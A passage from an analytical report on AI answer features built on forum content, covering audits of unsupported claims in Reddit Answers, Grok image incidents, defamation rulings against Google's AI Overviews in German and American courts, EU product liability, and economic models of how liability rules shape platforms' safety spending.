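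Answer tools can expose people through text in a similar way. Goyal and colleagues submitted questions, each based on a real post, with names and other identifying details removed. Answers still listed the original post as a source for 36% of the questions from large communities and 43% of those from small ones. A man who knows roughly what his former wife was worried about might therefore find her post without knowing her username. He would probably succeed less often than the researchers, who based their questions on the posts themselves. She could have deleted the post, but only if she had foreseen that someone might search for it this way.

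### How often answers drawn from forums are wrong

Well-known incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. Goyal and colleagues checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, half from questions that began in large communities and half from small ones. They looked for support in the comments each answer quoted, the other comments it listed as sources, and the eight most similar comments among those it had retrieved but not used.

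Two automated checkers tested whether the claims were supported. MiniCheck, a model built for this task, found no support for 28.8% of them, while GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Both checkers rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. If 8.7% of claims lack support and these are spread randomly across answers, about 60% of answers with ten claims will contain at least one unsupported claim.

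MiniCheck's higher figure of 28.8% is probably too high. MiniCheck is right only about 77% of the time on a standard test, so it must reject many claims that do have support. If it wrongly rejects supported claims at the same rate as it wrongly accepts unsupported ones, a true rate of about 11% unsupported claims would produce the 28.8%. That happens to match GPT-4o-mini's result, but the calculation is crude because it ignores that MiniCheck checked each claim against three sets of comments.

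Both checkers found unsupported claims most often in answers about finance, at rates of 37.5% and 13.5%. An invented claim about a pension or a tax deadline could cost a reader a lot of money.

Comments can support a claim that is dangerous. Somebody did write that heroin controlled their pain, so an answer that repeated this accurately would pass the audit. A claim can also be true without support from any comment. To measure harm, researchers would need clinicians or other experts to grade the advice itself, and ideally they would track what readers did with it.

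### What readers gain

Most of what Reddit Answers tells people comes from its sources. Both checkers found support for 69% of the claims. The answers are also less abusive than the comments they draw on, with an average toxicity score 87% lower, which may matter to someone asking about depression.

Answers can also take readers to forums they wouldn't otherwise have found. For questions from large communities, 62% of the retrieved posts came from smaller ones, which are often more specialized. But these posts were not necessarily more relevant. For 79% of the 589 questions Goyal and colleagues tested, no retrieved post matched the question as closely as the post the question came from.

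Reddit's usage figures measure how many people search the site, not whether searching helps them. Goyal and colleagues did not study readers, but they suggest an experiment in which people face the same decision after reading the threads, a Reddit answer, or a general chatbot's answer. They also cite research in which AI summaries of online discussions changed people's impressions of what the majority thought. A summary could therefore save a reader time but leave them mistakenly believing that most people recommend kratom.

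### Incentives, difficulty or error

Business incentives, technical difficulty and plain mistakes are all possible causes of these failures. The three cases can't show how common each cause is, because they became news only after something went wrong, and a platform that held back a dangerous feature would rarely have been reported on.

Technical difficulty explains some of what happened with Reddit Answers, because nobody knows how to build a tool that answers every health question safely. But it was easy to keep the tool's answers out of threads in medical subreddits, and Reddit did much of this within days. It is plausible that whoever designed Related Answers simply didn't think about medical forums. Yet Google's glue answer had already shown what can go wrong when AI answers draw on forum posts, and Reddit already had a way to filter topics, which it used to exclude some mature ones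 from Answers.

Reddit also had a commercial reason to show Answers in as many places as possible. On an earnings call later that month, its executives talked about making the tool more visible in conversations. Bad medical advice would mostly hurt readers, who could seldom hold Reddit accountable. The lack of an off switch fits this explanation, because every community that opted out would have reduced the tool's use. Rules Hub needs moderators' cooperation, so Reddit had more reason to make it optional. But Rules Hub came later, and Reddit may have learned from complaints about Answers.

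Business incentives explain less about planted posts, because Reddit's interests mostly match its readers' here. A seller who plants a recommendation gets free promotion that Reddit would rather sell as advertising, and planted posts make the archive less valuable to the companies that license it. Planting continues mainly because sellers disguise their posts well and wrongly flagging genuine posts does harm. Reddit may still spend less on detection than readers would want, since Reddit isn't the one harmed when someone injects a bad peptide.

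The evidence for the incentive explanation is strongest for Grok. Vergnolle argues that its safeguards were missing "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, but none assessed Grok. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. X announced its restriction within days of Ofcom's first contact, which suggests that it could have imposed the restriction before launch.

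The Canadian finding is consistent with Vergnolle's account, though she is a critic with a forthcoming study on the subject, and her figures for the safety team and the number of users come from other sources. It is less clear that X was pursuing profit. X sells advertising, and few brands want to appear next to such pictures, so a company that cared only about revenue might have blocked them from the start. Vergnolle also cites a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If they are right, the company had a financial motive that advertisers couldn't easily counter. But Musk's preference for an "edgier" chatbot could also explain why X accepted the risk.

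## Who is legally responsible for what an AI feature says

Someone harmed by an AI answer might sue the contributor whose post went into it, the platform that runs the feature, or the company that supplied the model. Who is liable depends largely on whether the platform was hosting another person's words or publishing its own.

### Hosting and speaking

A platform hosts another person's words when it stores or displays them. It speaks when it makes a statement of its own, as Reddit does in a letter to shareholders. If Reddit falsely accused a plumber of fraud in that letter, he could sue Reddit just as he could sue a newspaper. If a contributor made the same accusation in a post, the plumber would normally have to sue the contributor rather than Reddit.

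Hosts have more legal protection in the United States than in Europe. In Europe, search engines and hosts are usually liable for other people's content only if they know it is illegal and fail to remove or block it, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026). In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Since 1997, American courts have applied it even to services that ignored a complaint. It does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, including copyright.

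A service loses this protection for content if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. Almost anything a website does to a post could count as development, so courts needed a narrower test. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asked whether the service had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter listings. The court refused protection for this because the alleged housing discrimination came from the site's own questions. It granted protection for a comment box where users could write whatever they liked.

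A platform without immunity can still win a defamation case, because a private person suing over a false statement that damaged their reputation must generally prove that the speaker was at least careless.

### One accusation in five forms

In the boiler thread, suppose the woman names her plumber as John Smith and her accusation is false. Elsewhere on the site, somebody mentions a different John Smith who went to prison for fraud. The platform could use her post in five ways:

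| Use | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
| Shown | Her post, in its thread |
| Ranked | Her post at the top of a personal feed |
| Quoted | An answer containing her words, "John Smith botched our boiler" |
| Summarised | "John Smith installs boilers badly." |
| Merged with another post | "John Smith, who went to prison for fraud, installs boilers badly." |

Section 230 clearly protects Reddit when it shows the post. Reddit can't investigate every post and comment. If it were liable for them, it would probably delete any complaint that a business disputed, including the true ones. But this immunity is hard on Smith, because the woman may be anonymous or unable to pay him, and Reddit can keep selling advertising next to her post even after he proves it false.

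American appeals courts disagree about whether immunity covers ranking. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that matching content to users' interests is part of publishing it. Every site has to put posts in some order, and moving the woman's post up the page doesn't make it more false. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit refused immunity after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" she had seen in a recommended video. The court treated TikTok's choice of videos for her as the company's own expression. That reasoning fits a feed aimed at one child better than a list sorted by votes, whose order mostly reflects what users did.

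A quotation can change a contributor's meaning even when it keeps their words. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google search excerpt placed his name beside a phrase about indecency with a child, which came from a different court case listed on the same page. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because the text was someone else's. But in the Roommates.com case, the Ninth Circuit said an editor would lose immunity for removing the word "not" from a message that a person "did not steal the artwork". An answer box that quotes "John Smith botched our boiler" but drops "or so I thought at first" changes the meaning in much the same way, although no person decided to make the cut.

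Whether Section 230 covers a summary is less clear. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Yelp's star ratings, which Yelp calculated from users' scores, were still based on users' content. A platform can argue that an AI summary combines users' sentences as Yelp combined their scores, and that the accusation was already in the woman's post. Smith can reply that she never provided the sentence "John Smith installs boilers badly", because the model wrote it and she complained about only one job. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) treats Google's AI Overviews as a much clearer case than curated feeds, whose status has been debated for years.

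The argument for immunity is weakest when the model merges two posts. The platform can still argue that its software only rearranged what other people had supplied, as Google's did in O'Kroley's case. But a search excerpt is visibly made of fragments, while the merged output is a complete sentence making a claim that nobody posted. Smith has no one to sue over that claim unless the platform counts as its creator.

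At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI output that goes beyond selecting or digesting content. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Baughman, a lawyer who works on free speech cases, makes the same argument in *Defamation by chatbot*. None of these opinions binds a court.

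If courts apply the test from the Roommates.com case to AI features, they may protect faithful summaries but not invented claims. They would then have to compare each disputed sentence with the posts behind it. The unsupported claims that Goyal and colleagues found in Reddit Answers would probably lose protection. The answer about heroin might stay protected because it relied on a real post. The test would therefore help people like Smith more than readers who follow bad advice.

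### The Munich injunction

A German court has ruled on an AI answer that mixed up two companies. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to other companies and said it lured customers into subscription traps. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

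The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Each violation can cost the company up to €250,000. Google had argued that it was merely summarising other people's pages and should have to act only after notice of an obvious violation. It also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

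PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* divides the court's reasoning into three parts. First, the overview used its own words and structure, including a section advising readers what to do. Second, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made, including the connection to the other companies. Third, if the court had treated the overview like an ordinary search result, the publisher might have had no remedy. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages for claims they had never written, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

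The court also found that Google could have checked the overview against its sources. German law has long exempted search engines from checking the pages they link to, partly because people need them to use the internet. The judges did not consider AI Overviews necessary in the same way, since people can still find pages through ordinary links. They held that the overview's links did not excuse Google either. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and the judges applied the same reasoning to an overview that makes sense by itself.

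The most important part of the ruling for platforms such as Reddit concerns customer reviews. Google submitted reviews and forum posts in which people complained of paying for subscriptions they did not receive or of having trouble reaching customer service. The court held that reviews by unknown users do not prove that such complaints are true. Because the claims could seriously damage the publisher's reputation, Google had to prove them true and failed to. Google had also adopted the complaints by rewriting them as its own statements.

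Reddit Answers rewrites users' comments in a very similar way. If a German court followed this reasoning, Reddit would need evidence about John Smith's work to defend the sentence "John Smith installs boilers badly", and could not rely on the woman's post. This rule is stricter than one that protects every faithful summary, because a faithful summary can still be false.

The ruling is only an interim injunction, a fast order based on provisional evidence. It awards no damages, and such an order doesn't require proof that Google was at fault. The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, since the publisher had complained twice. It also rejected two of the publisher's requests. One concerned a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other concerned a statement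 that did not appear in either overview.

Google said on 12 June that it would appeal the German ruling against it (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The ruling was not yet final at that point, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature and dismissed a perfume company's claim (LG Berlin II, 2026). The company had objected that Google's AI answers named cheap imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers. The court held that users see AI answers as a new format for search results and don't expect Google to write content of its own. In its view, Google did not steer what the answers contained, because that depended on what other people had published.

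SKW Schwarz argues that the two rulings may be compatible. The Berlin case was about trademarks, so the court had to decide whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. The AI answers in that case also stayed close to the pages they linked to, whereas the Munich overview added new accusations. These differences explain the different results, but the courts still disagree about who controls an AI answer. The Munich judges held Google responsible because only Google can influence its algorithms. The Berlin judges thought Google had no decisive influence on the content, even though it had built the system that wrote the text.

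*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could make companies suppress too much. This concern is serious if true complaints about a business disappear from answers along with false ones. But the woman's post would still be on the forum, where readers could judge it for themselves.

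In September 2026 a third court, the Aachen Regional Court, followed Munich. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a doctor discovered that Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He wrote to Google the same day, but it declined to act, and a letter from his lawyer on 15 September had no effect. The court banned the statements on 24 September, less than four weeks after he first learned of them. It observed that Google could have found the mistake by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI.

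The Aachen case shows how easily a platform can correct a mistake once someone complains. It is less useful for deciding how much a platform must check in advance, because the court relied partly on Google's knowledge of the mistake. Pfitzer compares it to an earlier German decision about false statements by Grok on X, so a court has already applied the same approach to a social media platform.

A case of this kind can also succeed only if the AI answer is wrong. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected plastic surgeons' claim over an AI Overview about penis enlargement because the text, read in full, was "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. The judges accepted that a false overview could break competition law, since Google dominates search and its overviews take visitors away from other sites.

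Platforms sometimes blame the person who typed the request. Another Munich ruling, a copyright decision (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), addressed that argument and held the operators of a language model responsible for infringing output because they control how it is produced. Responsibility may pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who types a simple prompt. The ruling was appealed. If courts extended the reasoning beyond copyright, X would have difficulty blaming a user who asked Grok in a few words to undress someone, although that user might also be liable.

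### American lawsuits over AI falsehoods

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, but no such lawsuit existed. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company sued Google in a Minnesota court in March 2025, and counts at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years. Baughman later described the case as still pending.

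Wolf River has unusually good evidence of harm because it can identify customers who read the claim and left. Mark Walters, a radio host, had no such evidence when he sued OpenAI in Georgia. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money, but the journalist checked the claim, realised it was false and never published it. In May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and other signs that it was unreliable. She also found that Walters had not proved fault or damage.

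The Munich court rejected a similar argument about readers who know that AI makes mistakes. The facts explain some of the difference. The journalist was using a chatbot with prominent warnings and had a document he could check, whereas Wolf River's customers were using an ordinary search engine and apparently believed what they read. A platform that advertises its answers as trustworthy will also have trouble arguing that no sensible person would believe them.

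Two other cases ended without a ruling on who is responsible. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. A court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and they settled in August 2025. No court decided in these cases or in Walters's whether Section 230 covers AI output, so platforms remain uncertain about their immunity. A settlement gives them little basis for predicting how a court would rule in another case.

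If a platform can appeal as soon as a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence, the plaintiff may wait years for evidence. If the platform must wait for a final judgment, the plaintiff can first demand internal documents, such as pre-launch test results. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling in *California v. Meta* dealt with such early appeals. The case arose from claims that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked, and did not concern AI output.

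### When advice causes an injury

Defamation law does not help a reader who closes the wrong valve while following an AI answer and floods the kitchen. This reader would have to show that the platform was negligent, meaning it took less care than the law requires, or that the answer tool was a defective product. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, which means it pays for the harm the defect causes however careful it was.

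American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A platform could make the same argument about its AI's advice on boilers. But a platform does more than a publisher, because its software writes the advice. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge let a mother pursue product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. The parties later settled, so the case does not establish how far such claims can go.

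The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers. Even a free answer box can count as a product if a business supplies it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An AI feature launched earlier generally remains under the old rules unless its owner changes it substantially.

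The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, so John Smith couldn't use it over a false accusation. The owner of the flooded kitchen might be able to use it, but she would have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the flood. If proving this is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, a court can presume either point once she shows it is likely.

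Her biggest problem is that the directive's introduction excludes information from the definition of a product. This follows a 2021 case, *Krone-Verlag*, in which an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave a horseradish treatment on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

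A platform will argue that bad advice from an answer box is information too. The injured reader can answer that her complaint is about the software, which regularly picks comments with many votes and leaves out the replies that correct them. Her argument is stronger if testing reveals a repeated fault than if the tool accurately passed on one person's mistake. Courts have not yet decided how to distinguish software from information. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, so many of these cases will fall under national negligence law.

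### Who pays under the contracts

Contracts can move the cost of a claim from one company to another, but they don't bind people who never agreed to them. Battle's case went to arbitration because Microsoft argued that he had accepted its user terms. A plumber who has never had a Reddit account hasn't accepted Reddit's terms, so its disclaimers don't stop him from suing.

Reddit's user agreement places much of the risk on contributors. They promise that they have the rights needed to license what they post, and the agreement includes the line "you alone are responsible for Your Content". They also agree to cover Reddit's losses if someone sues it over their posts or their use of the site. Except where the law forbids it, Reddit limits its liability to a user to $100 or the amount the user paid it in the previous six months, whichever is greater.

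Few contributors could pay a large indemnity. Suppose a court orders Reddit to pay John Smith $200,000 because Reddit Answers accused him of fraud. The woman wrote only that he had botched her boiler, so she could argue that the accusation of fraud was not her content. Even if she lost that argument, she might have only $10,000 in savings. Reddit would have to pay the other $190,000 itself, and pursuing her for her share would bring it terrible publicity. The clause may discourage people from posting accusations, but it isn't a realistic way for a platform to recover its losses.

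X's terms, revised in January 2026, make users responsible for their prompts and the outputs as well as their posts. This may help X in a dispute with the person who prompted Grok, but the terms can't bind a woman whose photograph somebody else uploaded. The Munich copyright ruling also suggests that courts may look at who controls the model, regardless of the terms.

Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI are not public, so it is unclear what Reddit promises about the posts or who pays if an answer defames someone. Reddit could reasonably warrant that it has the right to license the posts, but it would be reckless to warrant that they are true, because one false comment among billions would break the promise. A licensee probably has to accept the risk of false posts itself, and the Munich court gave it another reason to do so by treating the AI answer as the search company's own content.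 The woman's terms with Reddit give her no say in how the two companies divide the cost.

Model suppliers offer more protection against copyright claims than against false answers. Under its standard cloud terms, Google promises to defend business customers against claims that Google's training data, or the unaltered output of certain AI services, infringes intellectual property. The indemnity does not cover defamation or injuries from bad advice. If the same terms govern the model behind Reddit Answers, Reddit itself would have to pay John Smith. Reddit may have negotiated better terms, but the price, any cap on Google's liability and any promise about accuracy are secret.

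Contracts will have less effect on claims under the new EU product rules, because companies can't use their terms to limit or exclude what they owe an injured person. The supplier of a defective component, which can include software, may also be liable alongside the company that built it into the final product. A reader injured by Reddit Answers could therefore try to claim from both Reddit and Google, but a court would have to accept that the tool was defective and that her complaint wasn't just about information. The two companies could still agree privately on how to split any compensation.

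## How liability rules change what platforms spend on safety

A platform has more reason to spend on preventing a harm when it expects to pay for a larger share of that harm. This share also determined whether platforms tested their tools in the launch game.

### A care-spending example

As an illustration, suppose an answer tool can cause a harm that costs 100. If the platform spends e on care, such as testing and filtering, the harm occurs with probability 1/(1 + e). It is certain if the platform spends nothing and has a one-in-ten chance if the platform spends 9. The total expected cost is the spending plus the harm that remains:

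e + 100/(1 + e)

Suppose a platform spends e on safety and the remaining harm is 100/(1 + e). The total of spending and harm is lowest when e is 9. A platform that bears only a share s of the harm minimizes e + 100s/(1 + e) instead, so it spends 10√s − 1, or nothing if s is below 1%.

| Share of the harm the platform bears | Spending on care | Expected harm that remains | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
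| All | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| A quarter | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the platform's share of the harm from nothing to a quarter saves 76, while raising it from a quarter to the whole saves only 5 more. Liability therefore matters most for harms that would otherwise cost the platform almost nothing. Even without a lawsuit, the platform might bear a quarter of the harm to readers who get bad answers, because they may leave, but it bears almost none of the harm to a plumber who has no account.

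The exact savings depend on the formula, in which the first few units of spending prevent much of the harm. If only one expensive test could catch a danger, a platform that bore a quarter of the harm might skip the test. Damages can also be too high. A platform that had to pay double the harm would spend about 13 on safety, and the total cost would rise to about 20.

In an ideal market, platforms would take enough care without liability. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, describe a firm whose customers know how risky its product is and pay less for it if it is riskier. The firm then bears the whole cost of accidents through lower prices, and lawsuits would only add legal fees. This reasoning fails when customers can't observe the firm's care or when the harm falls on somebody else, and both are often true of AI answers.

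### When the wrongdoer can pay

Often, other parties could have prevented the harm as well as the platform. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful, and examines when the platform should pay for the harm those firms cause. The longer discussion paper (Hua and Spier, 2024) gives the formulas behind the numbers below.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform shows its readers supplement advertisements and that one seller in ten is dishonest. An honest seller gains 10 from reaching a group of readers and harms nobody. A dishonest seller gains 20 because his product is cheap to make, but the product has a 50% chance of causing harm of 100.

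If a court can make the dishonest seller pay in full, he expects to pay 50 for a gain of 20, so he stays away. Making the platform liable as well would achieve nothing.

Now suppose the dishonest seller is judgment-proof, meaning that he has no money a court can take. The advertisement is worth 20 to him and only 10 to an honest seller, so any price high enough to keep him out would also drive away the honest sellers. The platform therefore charges everyone 10. Since dishonest sellers pay as much as honest ones, the platform has no reason to find and remove them unless it is liable for the harm they cause.

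If the court could take 30 from the dishonest seller, his expected payment would be 15 and the advertisement would be worth 5 to him. The platform could then keep him out by charging 10. It would do so even if it faced no liability itself, because nine honest sellers paying 10 each bring in more than ten sellers paying 5 each.

Full liability for the judgment-proof seller's harm would make the platform search too hard for dishonest sellers. Each one who stays costs society 30, the expected harm of 50 minus his gain of 20. The platform earns 10 from him, so it loses the same 30 if it expects to pay 40 in damages. It should therefore pay 80 of the 100 in harm whenever the harm occurs. This calculation counts the dishonest seller's profit as a benefit to society, as economists usually do. A court that gave no weight to what he keeps would make the platform pay the full 100.

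### When users can refuse

In that example, readers who use the platform can't avoid the seller. Hua and Spier also consider marketplaces where users can decline to buy. Buyers who expect harm pay less, which reduces what the platform can charge sellers, so the platform has a commercial incentive to remove dangerous sellers. The strength of that incentive depends on whether buyers can see the platform's checks and how much of the harm buyers take into account.

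With the same numbers and a seller who can't pay, the formulas give these results:

| Situation | Best amount for the platform to pay, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Users can't refuse the contact | 80 |
| Users can refuse, see the checks and consider half of the harm | 60 |
| Users can refuse, see the checks and consider all of the harm | 0 |
| Users can refuse and consider all of the harm, but can't see the checks | 78–80 |

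Buyers' ability to refuse a purchase has little effect when they cannot see a platform's checks. A platform that quietly cuts its checks keeps the same buyers at the same prices, because they can judge it only by what they expect of platforms in general. To account for the whole harm, buyers would also have to consider other people, such as a neighbour whose flat burns down because of a defective battery.

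Readers can ignore an AI answer, but they can't see how the platform tested it. Third parties, such as John Smith, the plumber in the earlier example, can't refuse to appear in one. By this reasoning, both groups need the platform to be liable for most of the harm its answers cause.

### Anonymous posters

Contributors often resemble the judgment-proof seller. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point out that people who cause harm online may be anonymous, live beyond the reach of American courts or lack the money to pay. Even well-known defendants may not pay in full. The families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School won more than $1.4 billion from Alex Jones, a broadcaster who had called the massacre a hoax. Jones went bankrupt and reportedly offered them $5.5 million a year for ten years, or about 4% of the award.

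When posting is free, a platform can't raise fees to deter bad posters. Requiring a deposit might deter some of them, but it would also discourage volunteers, such as a heating engineer who answers one question a month. The platform therefore has to rely on detecting and removing bad posts. If it isn't liable for what users post, as is largely the case under Section 230, it will remove false accusations only to the extent that users and advertisers care about them.

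Spier and Van Loo want the poster to pay first and the platform to cover what the poster can't. This still gives posters with money a reason to be careful. It also limits what the platform owes, though the platform would pay nearly all the damages for most anonymous posts.

### When the platform's own feature wrote the answer

Hua and Spier's argument changes when Reddit Answers invents an accusation, because no user wrote it and the platform is the main wrongdoer. Economists usually want the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply to pay for it. For a false post, that party is the poster, who can simply not write it. The platform can probably prevent an invented accusation most cheaply, because it chooses the sources, the model and the tests.

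Large platforms such as Reddit can also afford ordinary defamation awards, so they resemble the platform in the simple example that bears the whole harm and spends 9. A start-up with only 25 to lose would spend 4, as if it bore a quarter of the harm, however much it legally owed.

Responsibility is sometimes shared. If a peptide seller plants posts and an answer tool repeats them, the seller started the deception and the platform turned it into a recommendation. The seller should pay if he can be found, but he usually disappears, so the platform should bear some liability. Someone who asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph also shares responsibility with X, but X has a much weaker claim to reduced liability because it could easily have blocked such requests.

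### Strict liability or negligence

In the care-spending example, both rules produce the same spending if courts work perfectly. Under strict liability, the platform spends 9 because this minimizes its own total cost. Under negligence, a court sets 9 as the required level of care. The platform spends 9 and owes nothing, because spending only 4 would expose it to expected damages of 20.

The rules differ in who bears the remaining expected harm of 10, and this can affect how many people use a platform. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that when users pay nothing and are the victims, strict liability attracts more users than negligence.

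Suppose the figures in the example are cents per reader, and a free answer tool earns 30 cents in advertising from each reader. One reader values the answers at 6 cents. Under negligence, she expects 10 cents of uncompensated harm, so she stays away. Under strict liability, she expects to get the 10 cents back, so she uses the tool and gains 6 cents. The platform still makes 11 cents after care and damages. Compensation works like paying readers to join, which the platform can't do in cash without attracting bots.

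If the harm falls on John Smith instead of the reader, a free tool attracts the same number of users under strict liability and negligence, because compensating him gives the reader nothing. If the tool is paid, strict liability raises its price to cover Smith's compensation, so fewer people use it. Negligence attracts more users, but some of them value the tool at less than the harm it does to Smith.

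Hua and Spier's result for free tools assumes that users foresee the risk and expect compensation. Readers of AI answers probably do neither well, as Wolf River's lost customers suggest. Spier and Van Loo also cite research showing that platforms' hidden and complicated practices leave users poorly informed. Warnings are unlikely to solve this, since by one estimate a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they encounter.

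If the reader thinks the expected harm is 1 cent instead of 10, she uses the tool under both rules, so strict liability no longer attracts more users. She is still better off under strict liability, because under negligence she unknowingly loses 4 cents on average. The better reason to choose strict liability for AI answers is therefore that it compensates people who didn't foresee the danger, without requiring them to prove what the platform should have tested.

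Negligence can keep safety spending higher than strict liability does when many victims don't sue. If half of them sue, a platform under strict liability expects to pay for half of the harm and spends about 6 on safety. Under negligence, it still spends 9, because meeting the standard frees it from every claim. This advantage lasts until only a quarter of victims sue, when spending 4 and paying the occasional award costs the platform the same as meeting the standard. The true fraction could easily be lower than a quarter, because many people harmed by an AI answer never learn where the false claim came from.

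When some victims don't sue, courts can compensate by raising the damages awarded to those who do. Spier and Van Loo discuss GirlsDoPorn, a company that tricked women into making pornographic films and posted them on Pornhub. A court awarded 22 women $12.8 million, but there may have been as many as 400 victims. Scaling the award to cover 400 victims would multiply it by about 18.

Negligence also depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is. Courts can ask other engineers what a heating engineer should have done, but nobody has settled how many health questions a company should test before it launches an answer tool. Strict liability avoids this question but produces more lawsuits, which are expensive. Studies that Spier and Van Loo cite have found that victims receive only 40 to 57 cents of each dollar that defendants pay. Spier and Van Loo favour negligence in typical cases and suggest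 strict liability for the worst ones, such as child sexual abuse material, where reasonable care would still leave serious harm.

### Lawful posts and useful features

Liability can make platforms remove too much content. Techdirt's *Lessons From Making Internet Companies Liable For User's Speech* (2018) quotes a paper warning that small businesses are especially vulnerable, because unscrupulous rivals misuse removal notices against them. The same year, the US law FOSTA exposed platforms to legal claims over sex trafficking. Some platforms removed all related sexual content, including legal material, and critics said this pushed sex workers into more dangerous ways of finding clients.

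Spier and Van Loo reply that courts could adjust damages. In their example, a post causes 40 in harm to others, benefits readers by 15 and earns the platform 10. The harm exceeds the combined benefits, so the post should be removed, and damages of 40 would make the platform do so. If the post earned the platform 30, the benefits would exceed the harm, but damages of 40 would still lead to removal. Damages of 25, the harm minus the readers' benefit, give the right result in both cases. However, courts would struggle to measure what readers gain from a post. More practical safeguards include holding platforms liable only after notice and giving contributors a right to appeal.

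Hua and Spier find that mistaken removals can even justify higher liability, because a platform that loses money when it blocks honest firms will check too little. This result fits paying advertisers better than contributors, since a platform loses almost no money by blocking one honest post and so has little financial reason to avoid the mistake.

The danger to lawful posts is smaller for AI features, because a platform worried about a legal claim can leave a post out of its AI answers and keep it in the forum. Leaving it out still matters if most readers see only the answers, but it is much milder than deletion.

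Strict liability might also lead a platform to withdraw a useful feature. Suppose an answer tool earns the platform 15 cents per reader and gives each reader 12 cents of value before counting any harm. Care costs 9 cents per reader and the remaining harm costs 10, so the tool is worth having because its benefits total 27 cents and its costs 19. Under strict liability, the platform pays all 19 cents and loses 4, because it can't collect the readers' 12. Under negligence, it would keep the tool because it pays only the 9 cents for care.

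Reducing strict damages to 64% of the harm would also keep the tool running. The platform would spend 7 cents on care and 8 cents on damages and just break even. The total cost would rise only from 19 cents to 19.5. But withdrawing the tool is sometimes the right outcome. If readers got only 2 cents of value from it, the tool would do more harm than good, yet a negligence rule would keep it running as long as readers underestimated the danger.

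### Large firms and third parties

Big companies can more easily afford lawyers and testing teams, so liability might protect them from smaller competitors. But Spier and Van Loo cite a study of American industries between 1967 and 1980, in which rising liability risk led to roughly 20% more small corporations. This is less reassuring than they suggest, because small firms may have entered dangerous businesses partly because they had few assets to lose in a lawsuit. In that case, there would be more competition but less care. Requiring insurance could help, though it would also make entry more expensive.

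Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds that liability rules can discourage new platforms from entering even when the rules apply only to established ones.

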